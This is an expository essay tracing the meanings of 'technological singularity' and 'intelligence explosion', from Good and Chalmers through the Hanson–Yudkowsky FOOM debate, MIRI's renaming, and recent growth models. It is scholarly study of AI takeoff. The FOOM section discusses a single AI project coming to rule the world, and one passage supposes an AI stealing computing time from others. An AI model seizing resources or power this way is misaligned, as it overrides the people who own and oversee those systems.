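Chalmers added the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. He limited the term this way because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if defeaters included everything that could prevent a singularity. So if machines tried their hardest to design better ones and failed, his argument would be wrong.

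Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or the first AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. A single AI+ with a strong motivation to create successors would be enough to restart the process, though earlier ones might be able to keep it in check. Chalmers also asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the government might prevent AI+. They agreed that the risks would not lead the United States to try, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

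### If intelligence is not one quantity

The talk of 10% gains assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Many psychologists doubt this even for humans, and a scale that works for humans might make no sense for machines.

Chalmers answered with an argument that does not rely on intelligence. It requires one ability that helps whoever has it create systems with more of it. Programming is a plausible candidate, because a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Other abilities, which people care about more, must also increase with the first. If scientific reasoning improves with programming skill, an explosion in programming skill will also produce one in science. He summed this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that the systems use their abilities.

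This version withstands the objection, but its conclusion is weaker. Programming ability might grow explosively while wisdom, or the ability to settle a war, hardly improved. Chalmers replied that a system can build an ability into another system without having that ability itself. For example, being good at design probably wouldn't make a system happy, but it might make the system better at creating happy ones. As he said, how strongly such abilities would correlate is an open question.

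A subtler difficulty is that whether intelligence appears to explode depends on the scale used to measure it. If each machine scores twice as high as the one before, the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit. Converting each score s to s/(s + 1) gives the same machines scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, and none will ever reach 1. Chalmers acknowledged the problem and required a scale that fits people's ordinary sense of what counts as more intelligent, but that sense gives little guidance about minds far beyond human ones.

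### The institute's wording in 2012

In the same year as Chalmers's reply, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked for the institute, published the survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

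Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition compares machines with all of humanity, which avoids the gap in Good's comparison with one person. But it doesn't require any machine to design a better one. If a company ran a billion fast copies of one human-level AI, the copies together might soon outdo humanity, even if none was smarter than the original. That would fit Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition but not Good's or Chalmers's.

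Another of the institute's papers, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the two terms in the same way. In it, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion the technological singularity. They cited Vinge and Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky had put in schools other than Good's in 2007. Yudkowsky separated the ideas again in his 2013 paper, warning that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from the general economic or technological speed-up now often called a singularity.

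### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky had already spent late 2008 defending the idea of an intelligence explosion against Robin Hanson, with whom he shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Both expected thinking machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a single project could get so far ahead of everyone else that it would end up in charge. Yudkowsky called this event "FOOM" and, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, described it as a fast, local increase in capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

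Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and then described the closest real example, the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help a team build better computer tools, and by 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group then lost most of its funding and broke up in the 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones from the founders.

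Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance and the team makes it 50% better, the team improves by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half the performance, the gain is 25%. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the book, compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. By that rule, a team that eliminated 5% of its work would get only 5.3% faster. Most of the work in Engelbart's laboratory happened in his colleagues' minds, which he couldn't rewrite. An AI that could rewrite itself would be improving the part that did nearly all of the work.

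Hanson's main evidence was economic history. He counted three accelerations in growth, caused by the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and argued that the pioneers' advantage had shrunk from one to the next. The first humans replaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread through Europe, the invading farmers seem to have made up only 20 to 50% of the resulting population, because the locals learned to farm. Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. Hanson doubted that their descendants make up more than half of the people alive now, and even half would be less than a threefold gain in their share. He thought that ideas now spread too easily, and that producers depend on one another too much, for any one group to get far ahead of the rest.

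Yudkowsky thought the history of farming and manufacturing was the wrong evidence, because the same kind of brain had done all of it. He preferred to compare species. Humans and chimpanzees have mostly the same brain areas, but no number of chimpanzees working together could match one human scientist. He concluded that improving a mind can achieve things that adding more minds cannot. He asked whether history would have kept to the same timetable if researchers themselves had been running on the newest computer chips for the past fifty years. Hanson answered that models of growth already contain many feedback loops, such as larger populations producing more inventors, and that these had never let one party take over the world. He wanted theories to be tested on many familiar cases before they were applied to a strange one.

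Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a mind is made of. Hanson compared it to a city. New York has plenty of bad design, but a better-planned city built in an empty field would attract few residents because it would lack everything New York already contains. He thought an AI would likewise mostly need knowledge, and he admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought the ability to learn mattered much more than a stock of recorded sentences.

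Since then, systems that learn for themselves have far surpassed Cyc, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies built them at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better.

In December 2008, Hanson complained that there was "just not much there" at the core of Yudkowsky's case. By his estimate, an AI would need about sixty doublings of its capability within a week, or one every 2.8 hours, to go from unimportant to ruling the world. Yudkowsky answered that it might take some years to reach the critical point before the sharp rise, and that his argument would still work if the rise itself took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.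 A two-year rise is much more plausible than a one-week rise, but this was a larger concession than he made it sound, because the longer period also gives rivals more time to copy the work or stop it.

Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience moved towards Hanson, who argued against this. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* quotes him as saying that the shift was probably little reflection on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

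### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried to state the disagreement in terms that both sides could accept. His 2013 paper treats thinking as an investment. An AI uses mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and borrowed the letter k from nuclear engineering for the average number of further improvements that each improvement brings. He described three possible worlds.

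If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, linear improvements in performance require exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests a million units of work in itself might then get back only 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If it reinvests those 6 units along with the original million, the return rises to 6.000003. In such a world, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the cost, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

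If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has behaved roughly like this for decades, with people reinvesting what they produce and growth staying close to exponential. In this scenario, AI would take over more and more of the work, but no single system would contribute more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double in between a month and a year. That is gradual only compared with FOOM, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

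The "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above 1 and each round to be short. An AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. Who gains would also depend on which technologies have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that if AI has to improve chip technology as well as software, power would be spread more widely, among countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that make chips or the machines that produce them.

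Yudkowsky based his case for a high k mainly on human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer to evolve from *Homo erectus* than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the ape-like *Australopithecus*, but it did not. He admitted that this argument was incredibly oversimplified. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's commentary on Chalmers raised the further difficulty that only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so it will always find that its own ancestors succeeded, even if such success is extraordinarily rare.

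The most direct evidence against the argument comes from computers. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The summary also cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

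This is good evidence that hardware alone gives poor returns, but the conclusion again depends on the scale used to measure performance. Every 400 Elo points multiply a chess player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. This objection applies less to weather forecasts, because people can check them directly against the weather.

Better algorithms could also make up for some of the shortfall in hardware. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, can look for ways around an obstacle, whereas the bricks cannot push the control rod back out. But that search also takes work, and it may get harder each time.

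His paper doesn't give a value for k. Nobody could measure k directly in 2013, because AI systems did almost no AI research. He wanted both sides to write down the curve of returns they believed in, so that known facts about evolution, computer chips and economic growth could rule some of the curves out.

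## Why the institute and other researchers dropped the word

When Yudkowsky published that paper in 2013, the Singularity Institute had just renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On his personal website, he explains that "singularity" had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute began and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He says the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and tells readers to "forget the word".

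The date of this advice is uncertain. He calls the institute MIRI, so the present wording is from 2013 or later. But the same page lists a book that is "now supposed to come out in late 2006", so he may have made the complaint years earlier and only updated the name.

When Yudkowsky and his colleagues named their institute after the singularity, they already had to defend the word's meaning because others were using it in different senses. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, four months before the institute's founding, Yudkowsky admitted that people often used it for the pace of change. He explained that after Vinge introduced the term, others tried to calculate a date for the singularity by extending graphs. One compared Moore's law with the computing power of a brain and arrived at 2035. Others chose the year when engineers would be able to work with single atoms, or when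 life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year.

### How the name became a liability

In August 2011 the Singularity Institute had no plan to drop the word. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, argued in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that machines able to design AI would set off an intelligence explosion. But the plan's first priority was research on "creating a positive singularity", a phrase the plan did not define. The institute also hoped to take the Singularity Summit to countries such as Australia and to publish articles on Kurzweil's website. The Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and was starting to make a profit, so the institute was gaining money and supporters by using the word.

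*FAI FAQ draft*, a new list of frequently asked questions drafted the same year, gives the word "singularity" three meanings. These are the three schools Yudkowsky described in 2007, but the draft puts the intelligence explosion first and accelerating change last, whereas he began with accelerating change. The three meanings do not include the institute's own definition, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The later version, MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, keeps the passage about a machine that improves itself but uses it to define "intelligence explosion".

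In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to suggest other names for it. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (Muehlhauser 2012) describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary did not discuss. A friend in Britain avoided the word "singularity" when discussing the risks of AI, because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version "a bit mental". Muehlhauser blamed the confusion on the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, from which he said most people had learned Kurzweil's meaning of the word.

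Some readers supported him, including one who knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Others pointed out that the name attracted clever people who liked strange ideas about the far future, and one objected that the institute was considering an expensive and risky change "on the basis of mere anecdote". The evidence was anecdotal, but there were other cases. The science journalist John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The institute had encouraged this mistake by putting Kurzweil on stage at its conference every year.

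### The sale and the new name

Muehlhauser had told readers that the institute would "almost certainly" keep its name for at least another year. But on 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The university planned a larger conference covering all the subjects it taught. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to find another name.

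The official reason for the change, given in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, was "to reduce brand confusion" between the two organisations. In the university's press release, Muehlhauser added that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. The sale also suited the institute's plan to concentrate on research after twelve years spent largely on building a movement. The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a team working on friendly AI.

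The institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013, after what it called "much discussion and market research". Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded "too narrow or 'partisan'", and that a general name would still fit if the work changed. Muehlhauser had come close to calling the old name embarrassing in 2012, but the announcement did not describe it that way.

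Supporters mostly approved of the new name. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion from that week, one commenter reported that nearly everyone who did not know the two organisations well had confused them, including almost every journalist.

Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, argued in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that it and Singularity University had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity". In his view the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute, because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. He also thought the university had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, since it taught the next generation of gadgets and said little about the transformation Kurzweil expected in the 2040s. Some of its graduates had begun to say "I was at Singularity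 last week", as they might say "I was at Harvard". Fox concluded that it was time to stop using the word.

A commenter replied that the university would dispute this because it was trying to help people contribute to accelerating change, and Fox agreed that there was no point in arguing about words. The commenter had also looked into Fox's statement that Kurzweil once served on the institute's board. Judging by the minutes, there had been a misunderstanding, and for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was a director.

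Fox suggested that another advantage of the new name was that it avoided "artificial intelligence", a term he said the software industry had treated as taboo since the early 1990s. The institute did not give this as a reason, and the taboo did not last much longer.

### What other researchers did with the word

Academics had a different problem, because they had to know which claim they were discussing. Anders Sandberg presented his survey of definitions at a workshop in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2010. Sandberg found nine meanings:

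| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
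| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form, for instance when AI succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster | The world becomes more interconnected and less stable until there is a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

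Only the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence require a mind smarter than a human one. Most of the other meanings are claims about growth, and superintelligence could emerge without the growth they describe. Sandberg illustrated this with a model in which human intelligence stays the same and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. If people stay at 100 and machines start at 60 and gain two points a year, machines overtake people after twenty years without speeding up. The change might still seem sudden, because people notice differences between minds near their own level much more than differences between simple ones.

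Each of the nine meanings can also vary in scope and speed. The event might involve one small group or the whole economy, and it might unfold at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. That makes 72 possible claims, though some of the combinations make little sense. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, repeated the list and reported that some critics wanted people to stop using the term.

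The word's scientific meaning also caused confusion. Sandberg complained that people assumed a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and dismissed it as physically impossible. Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, thought Vinge's concept important but the term "not ideal". He wrote *We need a better word than "Singularity"* partly because the term clashed with its scientific meaning.

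*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues 2012), a collection of twenty essays with critical replies, kept the word and used a plural title. The essays covered the intelligence explosion, human enhancement and brain emulation, and the last part was devoted to scepticism. Two reviewers criticised the book or its subject. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski called "singularity" a buzzword whose precise meaning was hard to grasp. David Wood, of the discussion group London Futurists, admired the book but thought the contributors often spoke "right past each other".

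The institute's chapter shows the vocabulary changing. The *Table of contents* on the book's website lists it as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". In the institute's own copy, Muehlhauser and his co-author Louie Helm wrote of "an intelligence explosion or 'technological singularity'", putting the older term second and in quotation marks.

In 2016 Amnon Eden, one of the editors, tried to keep the word in use by defining it more strictly. Eden proposed that careful accounts of a singularity in this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. A single brilliant mind that changed nothing else would have met the institute's 2007 definition, but it would not meet Eden's. Kurzweil's smooth curves show plenty of acceleration but, less clearly, a discontinuity.

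Nick Bostrom, who had separated three ideas in the word "singularity" in 1998, avoided it in *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave two reasons. Writers had used the term "confusedly in many disparate senses", and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopianism. A clear definition could have fixed the first problem but not the second. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence". Readers who knew the singularity through Kurzweil would also have expected the argument to rest on graphs of economic growth. Bostrom wanted to avoid relying on these because he believed there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

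### Definitions for the public

Wikipedia's definition, by contrast, moved closer to the institute's. On 5 January 2013, its article on the technological singularity called it "the theoretical emergence of superintelligence through technological means". This set a higher bar than the institute's definition. The introduction named human biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces as possible causes alongside AI. The article's first sentence was unchanged in the version of 12 September 2014.

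In 2013, Wikipedia treated superintelligence as the singularity itself. A later, undated copy defined the singularity as the hypothesis that inventing artificial superintelligence will set off "runaway technological growth". By March 2026, Wikipedia defined it as an event in which technological growth "accelerates beyond human control", and described Good's intelligence explosion, which involves superintelligence, as the most popular version of the idea. Wikipedia's editors were making the intelligence explosion a kind of accelerating change while specialists were separating the two.

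LessWrong's entry changed less in the end. The institute's staff improved more than 120 pages of the site's wiki in 2012, including the one on the singularity. The entry listed several meanings of the term, from a time of fast change to the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, and then explained the three schools. According to LessWrong's undated record of changes, somebody later cut about 4,300 characters and left little more than a definition of the singularity as the point at which "recursively self improving AI" is dramatically more intelligent than humans and the future becomes unpredictable. The next version restored almost all of the cut text.

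On the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good, the word is still used mainly as a synonym for "intelligence explosion". The forum's *Intelligence explosion* defines the idea under that name and mentions in brackets that people sometimes call it a technological singularity.

### What the new terms gained and lost

The main benefit of dropping the word was that objections were more likely to address the claim being made. Proving Kurzweil's doubling times wrong does not rule out a machine designing a better machine, but readers often missed this when both ideas had the same name. The sociologist Ted Goertzel complained in a review of *Singularity Hypotheses* that many of its sceptics were still arguing with Kurzweil's popular work instead of with the essays in the book.

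However, people can use a new term as loosely as an old one. Muehlhauser's online book was first called *Facing the Singularity*, the title given in the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*. In 2013 it became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser 2013). In its introduction to the book, MIRI says that machines will surpass human intelligence this century and calls this event "the intelligence explosion". That is roughly the institute's old definition of the singularity, limited to machines. If the first such machine never built a better one, the explosion would still have occurred by this definition, but not by Good's.

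The new term also had less theory behind it than its precise wording suggested. Sandberg had found many mathematical models of economic and technological growth, but "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the subject, because a model would need some way to put limits on the abilities of superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper was a first attempt to say what such a model should contain.

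The institute and others gradually stopped including the enhancement of human brains. The term "intelligence explosion" does not exclude it, and according to the LessWrong wiki, people with genetic changes or computers connected to their brains might also start one. But the 2011 draft described only a machine, and so does the EA Forum. When the institute changed its name, its mission was to ensure that "smarter-than-human intelligence" benefits society. In a later list of MIRI's questions and answers, this had become "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence".

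Focusing on AI alone weakened one of the arguments for expecting a singularity. The institute used to list five routes to smarter-than-human intelligence and called them independent. As the 2013 Wikipedia article explained, every route would then have to fail for there to be no singularity. If each of five independent routes had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. With AI alone, it would be 20%. The actual gain from the other routes would be smaller, because several of them depend on the same advances in brain science and computing. AI has also progressed so much faster than the other routes that few people now need them to argue for a singularity.

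A definition that begins with a machine improving itself also makes it easy to overlook the long period in which people and machines improve it together. A reader of the 2011 draft objected that people had relied on computers to help design computers for decades, and that the human share of the work was shrinking as automation advanced. This reader expected smoother growth, whereas in the draft machines reach the human level and then suddenly take off. The institute's 2002 web page had included mixtures of people and machines, describing people with brain-computer interfaces who design better interfaces.

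In the naming discussion, one reader doubted that the institute should put "artificial" in its name, since the danger might come from an enhanced human brain that learned to improve itself. The institute chose a name with "machine" instead, which also excludes such a brain.

### Who kept the word

Vinge still used the word in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010), his notes for the talk in which he stood by his predicted dates. The notes begin with the idea that people may soon "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. The phrase "or become" allows for humans themselves becoming these creatures. Kurzweil kept the word for his 2024 book. Singularity University still had it in its name when it bought the news website Futurism, although its announcement was about "exponential technologies" (Singularity University 2019).

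Some writers kept the word. The Transpolitica page *What is the Singularity?* calls the singularity potentially the most important concept in human history, but expresses regret that there is so much confusion about it. It then adds another definition, a radical break in history triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans.

Journalists also kept using the word. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom published after his book *Superintelligence*, describes him as a former member of a movement whose followers expected a transformation "known as the Singularity". He had explained in the book's first few pages why he no longer used the term.

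Critics of these movements have kept the word as a label for other people's beliefs. The S in TESCREAL, an acronym that groups several of the movements, stands for "Singularitarianism". Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* explains this as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence "in the medium-term future". Apart from the rough date, this description closely matches the institute's 2002 definition, and it doesn't require the intelligence to be artificial.

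## When a feedback loop produces a mathematical singularity

People who model growth mathematically still use "singularity" in its exact sense, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. They ask how quickly a feedback loop speeds up and whether it would reach infinity on a definite date. Yudkowsky started from the same idea in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996. He begins with computing speeds that double every two years and asks what happens when AIs running on those computers do the research. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the next lines, in which computing speed doubles "every two years of work" and then "every two subjective years" of it. A mind running at twice human speed gets through a subjective year in six months.

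### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Suppose that AIs as able as human researchers take over the research when computer speed takes two years to double. They finish one doubling, move to the new computers and think twice as fast. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... gets as close to 4 as you like but never passes it. After ten doublings, 34 hours of the four years remain. After twenty, two minutes remain for infinitely many more doublings.

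Yudkowsky was not the first to work this out. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) traces such models back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and notes that Good never developed one. When Yudkowsky posted his version to the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996, he wrote that all you need is "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that it would double every two subjective years. Another subscriber answered the first objection by saying that gains in speed are enough if the machines start out about as intelligent as people.

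The second objection is harder to answer. The series assumes that every step of the research speeds up with the machines, but making a better chip takes experiments and factories as well as thought. Suppose that every doubling includes about a week of work, 1% of the time the first doubling took, that faster thinking can't shorten. The doubling time would then shrink towards a week but never below it. Computing speed would still double about fifty times a year, but it would never become infinite.

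Eugene Leitl, also on the list, complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. He was wrong that computing had already begun to level off, but memory bandwidth is the kind of bottleneck that the series leaves out. Yudkowsky later conceded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that better tools might speed up progress only slightly. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, a doubling under Moore's law might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, since computing power was not what held the engineers back. Even engineers who ran on the chips themselves would have to wait for the factory to make new ones.

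Yudkowsky had also become less sure that the reaction would reach infinity. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he wrote that it continues forever, reaches infinity after a finite time, or dies out at a level far above human intelligence, depending on whom you ask.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many models of the feedback loop use this equation:

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here I is the capability of AI, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c sets the overall pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed at which it rises. If p is 2, doubling the capability makes it rise four times as fast, and if p is 0.5, only 41% faster. With c = 0.5 and a starting capability of 1, the three cases look like this:

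| p | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | At t = 1.99 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 | No value |

The solution for the top row never stops growing, but it grows more slowly than any exponential, and the solution for the middle row is exponential. The solution for the bottom row is I = 1/(1 − 0.5t), which has a singularity at t = 2, where the denominator reaches zero. If one unit of time is two years, I reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, as in Yudkowsky's series.

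Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and all of them together take about fifteen times as long as the first. If p is 0.9, each takes 7% longer than the last, and the total time has no limit. A fairly small error in measuring p can therefore change whether a forecast contains a singularity.

One such prediction, about world population, has already been tested. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that the population had followed a curve with p close to 2 for about two thousand years, and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate began to fall within about a decade, and on the predicted date there were roughly 8.3 billion people.

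### What the equation measures

Unlike population, intelligence has no agreed scale, as Chalmers acknowledged. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows how the choice of scale affects these equations. In one of his examples, a capability grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly. Measuring the same machines by the logarithm therefore lowers p from 1 to 0.

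Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity. If a quantity becomes infinite at t = 2, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale therefore affects the date of the singularity less than it affects the shape of the curve.

Other conversions do remove the singularity. An AI that fails at one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a million completes about a million. If an AI improves from a 99% success rate to 100%, its number of tasks per failure rises from about a hundred to infinity. Ord worries that something similar could happen with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task, but it might still be bad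 at learning from few examples or at having new ideas.

Physicists had the same trouble with black holes. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the event horizon as well as at the centre, and physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came from his choice of coordinates.

Most recent models measure efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do, rather than intelligence. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Under the Singularity Institute's 2007 definition, more copies of an ordinary mind wouldn't be a singularity.

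### Hanson's past singularities

Robin Hanson used the size of the economy, which economists already estimate. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and counted at least two in human history. For about two million years, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming populations did.

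Growth within each era was roughly exponential, and a singularity in Hanson's sense is a sudden change in the doubling time, which does not involve infinity. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer had fitted much the same history with a single curve that rises towards infinity. Estimates of the distant past are too rough to show clearly which description is better.

Hanson suggested that another jump of 60 to 250 times could follow, after which the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months. Even doubling every three months would multiply the economy by 16 each year.

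Hanson thought that only machines able to do most human mental work could cause such a jump, because human time and attention are scarce everywhere in the economy. He expected these machines to be computer copies of human brains. A factory can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate human ones, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. None of this requires machines smarter than people, so his singularity could happen without the one the institute defined.

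Hanson's evidence for the timing was thin. Output or population had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which made the next transition look overdue. But he also compared the industrial era with an earlier one, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, and this gave a date of around 2075. Two or three past transitions can show that growth rates sometimes jump, but they give little information about the size or date of the next jump. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish either to expect all the patterns to continue or to ignore them.

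### Three loops through AI research

Hanson treated the economy as a whole, but AI research could speed up long before the rest of it. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research nonprofit, distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion by the parts of AI development that AI would have to take over:

| Intelligence explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay today | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
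|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% | A trillionfold (10^12) |
| AI-technology | Software and the quality of chips | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | Software, chips and the number of chip factories | Years, to build a factory | About 90% | 10^23 |

They call these odds, which leave out regulation and war, very rough. The last column refers to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. That column assumes energy captured on Earth, and collecting all the sun's output would allow a further billionfold increase.

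The slowest explosion, in which robots can build everything needed for more robots and chips, is the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots would double their output, and any improvement in their design would increase it further. Software progress is not guaranteed to accelerate, because good ideas may run out.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill deliberately set no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion. Their definition also includes cases in which AI makes progress much faster once but the pace doesn't rise further. This definition is looser than Good's idea of machines that keep designing better machines.

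### When research pays for itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out the condition for software progress to accelerate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their simplest example, a fixed set of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

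Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, 1.5 times as many as the last. Two researchers write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by that factor while the number of researchers doubles, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series is over in eight months. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. The doublings get faster only if each one needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

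Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If the returns are 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year, so progress could be very fast at first even if it is slowing down.

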